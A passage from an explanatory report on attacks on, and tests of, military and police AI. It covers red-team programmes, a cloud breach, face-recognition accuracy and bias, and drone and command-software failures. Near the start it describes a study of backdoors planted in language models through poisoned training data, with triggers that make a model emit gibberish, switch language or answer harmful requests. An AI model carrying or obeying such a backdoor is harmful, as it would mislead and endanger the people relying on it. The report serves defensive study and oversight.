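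The figure of 250 comes from the models trained from scratch, whose backdoor only made them produce gibberish. An opponent might use such a backdoor to make an assistant useless at a bad moment, but the result does not show that 250 documents could make one leak secrets or give subtly false advice. The researchers tested other behaviour in experiments that used less computing power. In one, they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so that the trigger made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In the fine-tuning experiment, a hundredfold increase in clean data made little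 difference.

Researchers do not yet know whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later ones. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was also small compared with today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The trend in the results gives no reason to think that size will protect those models, but nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question.

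The companies that make the assistants on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil train on text from the public web, so an adversary could in principle use this route. Vehicle detectors learn from pictures, which the study did not cover, but Bastian's diagram includes an enemy who arranges the scene in front of the cameras to poison the data. If the finding carried over to images, an army could not protect itself by diluting such footage with more of its own.

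Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage: the attacker must act first, so the defender can then examine both the training data and the finished model. This helps only a buyer with access to both, and an army that licenses a commercial model may not be able to see the training data.

### What has happened in the field

In 2019 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, listed the military and law enforcement among the five areas most immediately exposed to attacks on AI. Six years later, DARPA wrote on the web page for its *SABER* programme that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Both statements can be true, because a system can be open to an attack that nobody has yet shown to work outside a laboratory.

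DARPA was also making the case for a new programme when it wrote this, and it called the risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" without claiming that the technology was safe. Successful attacks of this kind may also leave little public evidence. An army that can hide its tanks from a detector has good reason to keep the method secret, and the other side may never learn that it missed them. The RAND study estimates that engineers would need days to weeks to develop a fix for an attack they had noticed, but it says that the time needed to notice one varies widely and depends partly on luck.

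There is better evidence of people using older methods to hide from machines. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres placed there make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks and pointed lasers at cameras, partly for fear of face recognition. Both cases show people adapting to AI, or to the AI they believed they faced, but neither shows that a particular model failed as a result. The tyres may have had other purposes, and masks also hide faces from police officers.

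Decoys deserve more study than they have had. In the RAND study's scenario, AI sifts surveillance images and people check whatever it flags. An enemy could flood those people with false alarms until they ran out of time or stopped trusting the system, and would only need to know what the model is looking for. The researchers left this out because they lacked the time and money. They concluded that attacks on military AI are less dangerous than academic papers imply, but that conclusion covers only attempts to hide things and may not hold for attempts to make the AI detect things that are not there.

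SABER is supposed to replace this guesswork with measurements. After four months of planning, its red team is to spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a drone, with four experiments in each period. The ground vehicle's developers try to make it cross rough terrain faster, while the red team tries to slow it down by misleading its perception. The drone experiments measure how often it completes a reconnaissance or strike mission. The attackers may combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare.

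The programme scores the red team with the formula

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, and $T$ and $C$ are both 0.5. Then $R$ is 2. If a better attack halves the speed again, $P$ falls to 0.25 and $R$ rises by 20% to 2.4, which is the gain the programme requires by the third experiment.

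The red team would gain exactly as much by preparing the original attack in half the time. That is a sensible way to measure the red team, because a quick and cheap attack is a more realistic threat. But a commander who wants to know how badly the vehicle can fail would need to see $P$ separately. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that it would heavily emphasize new and varied attack effects, and that repeatability was also important. Repeatability probably matters more to the army that owns the vehicle, since an enemy can plan an offensive around an attack that works every time.

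DARPA announced the programme in March 2025, but at least some of the contractors received funding much later. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Neither announcement includes results, and none seem to have become public since. Bastian's plan makes part of the work classified, so some of the findings may never be published. So far, SABER is evidence that the Pentagon takes the problem seriously, but not of how large the problem is.

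### The Cloud One breach

By contrast, ordinary hacking of military computers certainly happens. In October 2026, US Air Force staff set out to upgrade Cloud One, the platform that hosts many of the service's applications, and discovered that intruders had already broken in. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack*, which relays a November report by Reuters, says the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the rest of the platform. Some applications on Cloud One handle data from air-defence radars across North America, and others track bombs and rockets at more than 200 sites.

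The public does not know who the intruders were, when they got in or what they took. They did not compromise any classified or mission-critical systems, according to Associated Press reporting cited in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). No compromise of an AI model has been reported. The Air Force will not discuss the security of particular systems, so the reported extent of the breach is based on unnamed sources and could change.

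The breach matters for AI because models and their training data sit on platforms of this kind. In 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of CDAO, moved its development work to Platform One, a set of software tools that ran on Cloud One, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange Keynote* (2021). It is not clear whether any such work was still there in 2026. In principle, an intruder with enough control over a platform that holds a model could copy the model, poison its training data or replace it with an altered version, all without printing patches or planting documents on the web.

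An intruder with that much access might not bother with the AI, since someone inside the network could do more destructive things. Zhang and colleagues assumed physical attacks in their scenario partly for this reason. But destructive attacks reveal the intruder. If the intruder instead makes a detector overlook one type of vehicle, the damage could last for a whole campaign, and the army might blame bad weather or poor training data.

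The advantage of intrusion depends on the target. When Smith and Ingram call it the more practical route, they assume that the attacker can get access, which is the difficult part. Classified networks should be harder to enter than Cloud One, and breaking into a server does not help an enemy who needs to hide from a drone already overhead. Even so, the National Academies study considers strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. It would therefore be a mistake for an army to harden its detector against printed patches while leaving known security flaws in the server unfixed.

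The intruders had entered Cloud One earlier in the year, and the Air Force noticed only when it came to upgrade the platform. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force who has criticised the service since he resigned in 2021, told DefenseScoop that it should be able to detect such breaches in minutes. Andrew Lohn, a researcher on the RAND study who is now at Georgetown University, also wants the armed forces to plan for fast recovery, though he concedes that this depends on noticing the attack first.

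## What have tests of police face recognition found?

There are few public measurements of how well military AI withstands attack, but the UK has published detailed test results for the face recognition its police use. Most of these results come from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, which has tested software from four suppliers on pictures of the same 401 people.

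The laboratory reports two rates for searches against a list, which may be a database of custody photographs or the watchlist for a street camera. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that return a match. The match threshold and the length of the list can both change these rates, so the rates are hard to interpret without them.

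### The software behind the national database

Police search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's test of this software, which used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. Testers mixed one custody-style photograph of each person with about 180,000 real custody photographs, then searched for that person using other pictures, including selfies and phone photographs like those an officer might take in the street. They ran 3,513 searches this way, and another 3,914 with the person's custody-style photograph left out, so that any match was wrong.

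When the software simply ranked the whole database by similarity, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But such a ranking puts someone first even when the right person is not in the database, so the threshold matters.

| Match threshold | False positive identification rate | True positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
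| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 found a few more of the right people but produced more than ten times as many false positives. The false positive rate at 0.80 averaged 2.7%, but it was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Among black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people. The gaps were much smaller at 0.85.

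In a database search, a false positive can make a suspect of someone in the database who looks like the person in the CCTV picture. The two people are usually of the same ethnic group and sex, so the harm also depends on whom the police are searching for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the searches followed national arrest figures. Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests it counted but 27% of the false top matches. For black women the shares were 1% and 9%, and for white men 69% and 29%.

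Real use differs from the test in at least two ways. The real database holds about 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), roughly a hundred times as many as the test, so each search is far more likely to find a lookalike. By the laboratory's rule of thumb, false positives rise in proportion to the length of the list while the rate is small, so the false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. The test photographs were also sharp and showed the whole face, whereas CCTV pictures are often poor.

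### Police raise the threshold, then lower it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Citing internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold far enough to remove most of the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. According to Biometric Update, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, gives slightly different dates. It says the council told chief constables of the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

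The fall from 56% to 14% may not mean that police lost three-quarters of their useful leads, because a possible match may be the wrong person. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. The loss on CCTV pictures could well be greater, because a blurred picture of the right person tends to score lower. Measuring it would require tracing the possible matches that disappeared and counting how many had identified the right person. Neither the council's complaint nor the inspectors' findings include such a count, so it is hard to say whether the reversal was reasonable.

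The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. That rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's table. If so, police were using the software in the range where the laboratory found large differences between ethnic groups. The Home Office's statement that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" would then understate the problem.

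The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of it only the week before. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, because the regulator was in regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The elected commissioners who oversee police forces said they had no evidence of harm to individuals, but that this seemed "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

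### A perfect score for the replacement

Some of the trouble may come from the software's age, since police use a 2020 version of Cognitec's software that the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought new software from another supplier, Idemia.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) gives results for the same people and photographs. On Idemia's scale, which is different, wrong matches scored at most 3,051 and right matches at least 3,981, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors of either kind for any group.

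This is a large improvement, but the software may still make mistakes in use. The laboratory identified the safe range using the same pictures that produced the perfect score. A database a hundred times larger will contain closer lookalikes, and some may score above 3,051. Poor pictures of the right person may score below 3,981. The Home Office has also said that the new software has no statistically significant bias, but this is true only at suitable settings. The National Physical Laboratory found that, at a much stricter threshold, the software recognised 95% of black men and 90% of black women, a statistically significant difference.

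The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026, which should help if they use real CCTV pictures. According to Biometric Update, HMICFRS recommended in a 2026 report that the Home Office have the new national system running by December 2027.

### Do people catch the errors?

Officials respond to the bias by saying that software never decides alone. A trained operator and then an investigator review each possible match, and both are supposed to seek other evidence. The laboratory did not test these checks, so its false positive rates do not measure how often people are wrongly suspected. HMICFRS examined the checks for its 2026 report and found them uneven.

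National rules require each force to audit at least 1% of its searches. Only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had met this requirement, according to figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Of the rest, 22 sent in an incomplete return or none, seven had no auditor, and two had auditors who could not access the database. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identity, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this, Biometric Update reports. In a Home Office survey answered by only 13% of eligible database users, nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

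Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software and taken inappropriate action. They could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. In November 2025 the police chiefs' documents recorded no wrongful arrests from database searches, but the audits were so patchy that this is weak evidence that none occurred.

Police held Alvi Choudhury, the Southampton man arrested over a burglary in Milton Keynes, for nine hours, according to the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. His arrest shows that human checks can fail where the Home Office relies on them. A single wrong match cannot show that bias was the cause, since any face recognition system will sometimes confuse two people.

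Police also have a good case that the technology helps them. A South Wales Police study found that identifying a suspect typically took minutes with face recognition and about 14 days without it, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). The factsheet also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police used face recognition on CCTV pictures and arrested him within 48 hours. HMICFRS adds that police now have less need to circulate suspects' pictures in the media.

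It is much less clear how many crimes the software solves. *Who polices policing AI?* (New Statesman, 2026) reports figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained for the year to March 2025. The force identified 10,431 suspects from pictures, of whom software identified 2,126, or about 20%, and people identified the rest. Neville founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, so he is not a neutral observer, and his figures do not show how many of the others the software could have found faster. In Scotland, police ran about 4,000 searches in 2023–24, and only about 2% produced a match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. That rate is not comparable with the laboratory's 99%, because many suspects are not in the database, but poor pictures clearly reduce matches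 a great deal.

### The wrong supplier's threshold in Essex

Live face recognition raises the same questions about thresholds, but a false match may lead an officer to stop somebody within seconds. Wilding and Boffey report that Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says police in London detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved who he was.

Essex Police said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives fair between ethnic groups. That figure came from a National Physical Laboratory (2023) test of NeoFace, the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. But Essex uses software from Corsight, a mismatch that Big Brother Watch pointed out, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

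A similarity score only has meaning within the software that produces it. Suppliers train their models differently and choose their own scales, which is why Idemia's scores run into the thousands. The laboratory warned in its Cognitec test that thresholds for different algorithms "are not directly comparable". Essex had been using a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale since August 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The NEC result therefore did not support Essex's setting.

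Essex paused its live cameras after their 77th deployment, on 26 August 2025. The public found out only in March 2026, when the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentioned the pause. The force says it stopped to review the results of two academic studies with its supplier, and not because of the mismatched threshold. It had commissioned both studies. One found a possible bias in the true positive rate, and the other found no significant bias. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify black people than others.

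This differs from the bias in the national database. A higher true positive rate for black people means that a black person on the watchlist was more likely to be identified than a white person on it. It does not mean that innocent black people set off more false alerts. The treatment is still unequal, but the remedy is to miss fewer white suspects, which raising the threshold would not do.

### Why one test found 89% and another 51%

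The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) finally tested the software Essex Police used. Testers replayed video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which the 401 people had each walked past the cameras about ten times among the crowd. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised them on 89% of those walks.

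University of Cambridge researchers sent paid actors past Essex Police's own cameras in the first half of 2025. Biometric Update reports that, at the same threshold, the system recognised only 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist.

Several features of the laboratory's test probably raised the rate it measured. Each person's watchlist photograph was a good custody-style picture taken on the day they were tested, while a real watchlist may contain a picture several years old. The testers asked people to walk through the cameras' field of view and not to look down at their phones. The weather was bright on all five days. Even so, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, a wider range than the laboratory found between ethnic groups.

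The software may have changed too. Essex says it worked with Corsight on an update after the pause, and the laboratory published its results nine months after the Cambridge experiment ended. It is hard to say how much of the 38-point gap each difference explains. The Cambridge figure is the better guide to the system Essex was running in early 2025, because it comes from that force's own cameras. The 89% is better treated as a measure of what the software can do in good conditions. Repeating the actors' walks with the current software would show how much the update helped.

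### How a longer watchlist changes an alert

To measure false alerts, the National Physical Laboratory ran the same videos against a watchlist of 180,000 strangers. The 3,988 walks produced seven false alerts, a rate of about 0.17%. Police watchlists are much shorter, so the laboratory reduced the rate in proportion to the list's length. This gave about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by for a list of 18,000, and about one per 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

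Those two rates are based on only seven alerts, all set off by three people. The laboratory's averages imply that one black woman set off five of them, on about half of her ten walks. She presumably resembled someone on the list. Most passers-by face almost no risk of a false alert, but a few may set them off repeatedly.

Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera. The shorter list would produce $50{,}000/57{,}000$, or about one false alert, and the longer list about nine. Whether an officer should trust an alert also depends on how many people on the list walk past. If $W$ is that number, $t$ the true positive rate and $F$ the number of false alerts, the share of alerts that are right is

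$$\frac{Wt}{Wt + F}$$

With ten listed people in the crowd, the shares are as follows.

| Watchlist | False alerts | Alerts that are right, if $t$ is 89% | Alerts that are right, if $t$ is 50.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 people | 0.9 | 91% | 85% |
| 18,000 people | 8.8 | 50% | 37% |

The longer list has this harmful effect only if the extra 16,200 people don't walk past. If ten times as many listed people also walked past, the share would return to 91%. Adding suspects to the list therefore helps a force if they live locally, but makes the results worse if they live at the other end of the country.

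Whether the software counts as fair can also depend on the length of the list. National police guidance suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for black women was about 1 in 375 with the longer list and 1 in 3,700 with the shorter one. The National Physical Laboratory therefore judged the same software unfair with the longer list and fair with the shorter one.

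The laboratory judged the software fair with either list at 55, the threshold Essex uses, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only three people set off false alerts at that threshold, so the test had little chance of finding a significant difference. All three were black or Asian. At a threshold of 45, which produced 48 false alerts, the false alert rate was 3.5% for black people and 0.1% for white people. The difference may well persist at 55, but at rates too low to detect in a test of 401 people.

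Essex resumed its deployments in April 2026. Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. A rate of 1 in 57,000 would have produced about six false matches. Essex may use shorter watchlists than the test did, or the test may have overstated the risk there, since about half of the people tested and two-thirds of those on its list were black or Asian. The count comes from the company that sells the software, and it leaves out wanted people whom the cameras missed.

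### Nobody in these tests was hiding

Nobody in the National Physical Laboratory's tests tried to defeat the software, for example with a mask, make-up or a lowered head. The laboratory acknowledges that some people in a real crowd deliberately avoid showing their faces, but it chose to measure accuracy on the faces that the system processes. Participants were free to wear sunhats and sunglasses, and several did because it was sunny. The photographs for the database tests all showed the whole face. The published results from Cambridge also do not include a rate for actors who were trying to avoid recognition.

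The 89% therefore applies to people who do not mind being found. Someone who knows that police want him has good reason to behave differently, and because live face recognition is overt, he may see the van and turn round. The tests are informative about errors that occur when nobody is trying to cause them, but they provide almost no evidence about evasion by criminals.

An adversary may also want the system to identify them as someone else. In a spoofing attack, a person shows the camera a mask or a picture of another face. The laboratory notes that a false alert can wrongly record that someone on the watchlist was at a place, and a spoofer could create such a record on purpose. In a merged photograph, software blends two people's faces into one picture that resembles both, so either person may match it.

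Police take custody photographs themselves, so it is hard to get a merged photograph into the current database. Eastern Eye reports that the Home Office has proposed letting police search passport and driving licence photographs as well. This would weaken that protection, because applicants can supply those photographs themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run separate evaluations of software that detects spoofed faces and merged photographs, but the UK police tests include neither attack.

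The nearest thing to an impostor in the UK data is a pair of identical twins. Neither Cognitec's nor Idemia's software misidentified one as the other, but comparisons between the twins scored as highly as genuine matches normally do. The National Physical Laboratory left those comparisons out when it calculated false positives, so even the replacement software's perfect score excludes the hardest case in the data. A red team could start with the method Essex has already paid for, in which actors on a test watchlist walk past the cameras, and add a bonus for each walk that triggers no alert.

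## What have tests and audits of military systems found?

No armed force seems to have published test results for a military AI system in service that are comparable to the National Physical Laboratory's counts of right and wrong matches. Most of the public evidence is American and consists of audits of how the Pentagon manages its projects, a leaked memo about the security of some command software, and press reports of trials that went badly. Leaks tend to be about failures and company announcements about successes, so neither gives much idea of how often a system works.

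Even the number of AI systems at the Pentagon is uncertain. Most US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not have to, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO had to choose Pentagon projects for that audit from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects, and officials thought the total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

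### An audit of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, examines how well the Pentagon follows its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. The 2021 memo behind the policy has six tenets, which cover areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told the US radio network NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that such a memo shows what the department wants done but is not a binding instruction.

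The GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. One official answered for each project between June and August 2025.

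Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said its requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system after fielding, and the other three did not know.

The six projects that identified risks may be in better shape than the four whose officials reported none, because a team that has identified risks must have looked for some. Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage and might not have had a monitoring plan yet. The GAO did not run any of the ten systems to see how well they worked. The survey recorded what one person knew about plans and paperwork, and a colleague may have known more.

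Ten answers are also weak evidence about the hundreds of other projects. Suppose the GAO had drawn its ten at random, and let $p$ be the share of all projects whose officials would not know about monitoring. The probability of getting three or fewer such answers is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ would have run from about 7% to about 65%, or from about 25 to about 250 of the 378 projects. The sample was not random, because it took one project from each organisation regardless of size, and the GAO warns against generalising from it. The survey also came before the January 2026 strategy directing the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, so the same officials might answer differently now.

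In the summer of 2025, three officials accountable for military AI projects could not say whether anyone would monitor the finished system. This is a small sample, but it can still show that a problem exists.

Bot Mutiny reports that, in the survey, the Marine Corps said tools for applying the Responsible AI policy were not available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive AI presumably runs. The Air Force said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. That makes it hard for the Air Force to look for poisoned training data, for instance.

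The audit also found gaps in central oversight. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, Military Times reports, and officials from four organisations said collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 remained unfinished in April 2026.

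These figures don't measure how well anyone tested a particular weapon. The Pentagon leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, and nine of the ten surveyed had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But three people cannot give much help to 378 projects. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit appeared.

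### Drone boats that stopped off California

In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off the California coast. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Towing them to shore took until nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the trial that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post, repeats its account.

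Stopping is reasonable for one boat when something goes wrong in calm, empty water, but it is much less safe when a dozen boats stop together among other ships, and in a battle they would be stationary targets. The number that stopped also suggests a shared cause. If each of the 30 boats had an independent 10% chance of stopping, 13 or more would stop in only about one trial in 430,000.

The Navy said its personnel handled the exercise safely, but its follow-up report on the trial said company representatives had misguided the military. According to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, four sailors added warnings of safety violations and potential loss of life, which was unusual for such a routine document.

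Anduril wrote in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot" (quoted in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*). DroneXL (2025) reports that the company called such failures, and what it learns from them, "an essential and unavoidable part of the development" of its products. A Semafor columnist similarly wrote that a company whose worst problem is failing some tests is doing very well.

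This is a good argument for tolerating failures in trials. A test programme in which nothing goes wrong is probably too easy, and it is far better to discover that a fleet can stop dead off California than in a war. But the argument does not address the sailors' complaints, which were about the danger to people in the exercise and what the company had told the Navy. A developer can learn from failures without creating either problem.

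It also does not cover failures in combat. TechCrunch reports that front-line soldiers from Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found that Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and that Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. LexisNexis' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that more than a year later, two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, one after a dive of 8,000 feet. The drones used in Ukraine and Florida may have been different versions with different faults, but soldiers had already depended on the Altius in a war while Anduril was, by its own account, still learning from failures.

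Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the failures Reuters documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She said the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments but gave no success rate, which makes the hours hard to interpret. Two crashes in 2,000 hours would be one per 1,000 hours, but the Ukrainian reports suggest there were more. A report from the Pentagon's operational test office, which is independent of the programmes that buy weapons, would be better evidence than either the leaks or the company's reply.

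The Navy has had similar trouble with other suppliers. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side and vaulted over the deck. Reuters reports that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

### The Army's memo on its command software

Anduril also leads work on the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so that they share the same data. The company won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

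The Army's own security assessment was much less favourable. In a memo signed on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote that the platform had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Pomerleau quotes this wording in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, which first made the memo public. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, as quoted by Stone, a Reuters journalist. Chiulli added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

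A secure system normally checks who users are, limits them to the data their jobs require, and records what they open. The NGC2 prototype let any authorised user reach all the data and did not record what they opened, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. The Army also found serious vulnerabilities in several applications from other companies. The Army memo advised treating the prototype as "very high risk", partly because an adversary was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect.

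A simple calculation shows why the limits on users matter. Suppose 1,000 people have accounts, and each account has a 0.1% chance of falling into enemy hands in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that the enemy gets at least one is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If each account opens only a small part of the data, the usual result is a small leak. If every account opens everything, a single captured tablet could expose the positions and plans of a whole division, and without a log the Army might never find out. (The numbers are invented.)

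Stone (2025) reports that Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated state of the programme. Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said developers had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work.

These replies are plausible, because the memo came only about two months after the contract and missing access rules can be quick to add. In that case the assessment worked as intended, since it found basic flaws while the system was still a prototype. But the claim that the flaws are fixed comes from the Army and its contractors, and no independent retest seems to be public. It is also unclear which application still needed work, or whether anyone had used the open access before it was closed.

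The memo also annoyed people who wanted faster purchasing. A speaker quoted in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) complained that the Army had gone back to "old practices" by putting its grievances in a memo instead of talking them through. An army should probably do both, because a conversation may well fix a flaw faster and a written assessment gives later testers a list to check the repairs against.

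The programme has since grown. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the platform's data layer, its first major award beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Soldiers used the system in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, the following month, and Army leaders have called it "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the platform now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, and that they had excluded suppliers who could not meet the security requirements. Excluding those suppliers is a sensible response to what Chiulli found, but his memo makes their first claim hard to believe.

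### Which part failed?

The boats' failure to accept their inputs appears to be a fault in ordinary software, and the Army's memo concerns access control and other security issues. Neither shows that a trained model gave a wrong answer, although reports often describe all these incidents as problems with AI. The distinction matters because a test that finds one kind of fault can easily miss the others.

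| Fault | Example | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Software mishandles a command | Drone boats reject their inputs and idle | Send the whole fleet normal, late and garbled commands, first in simulation |
| Access control is missing | Any NGC2 user can open all the data | Log in as a junior user, try to open restricted files, then check the log |
| A model gives a wrong answer | None that these incidents clearly show | Run the model on labelled data from realistic conditions and count its errors |
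| An enemy disrupts a signal | Anduril's Ghost drone struggles with Russian jamming | Fly the drone while a red team jams it |

The Daily Upside reports that the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone, had trouble in Ukraine when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation. This is one of the few public cases in which an adversary deliberately made such a system perform badly, but the jamming affected the drone's navigation signal and, as far as is known, not its AI model. Other failures involved hardware, such as a mechanical problem that damaged the engine of Anduril's unmanned fighter jet during a ground test.

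The drone boat could have hit the stalled vessel for several reasons. It may have failed to detect the vessel, which would be a model fault if a trained model did the detecting. It may have detected the vessel but not steered away because of a fault in its route-planning software. Or a person may have sent it a bad command. A video of the collision would look the same in each case. To find the cause, engineers would need the drone boat's logs and sensor recordings. They could then rerun the detector on the recordings to see whether it detected the stalled vessel.

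Faults can also combine. The Cloud One breach suggested that an intruder who gets in through weak access control could tamper with a model. But fixing the access rules on NGC2 would not make its target suggestions more accurate, and even a very accurate detector is of little use on a boat that does not respond to commands.

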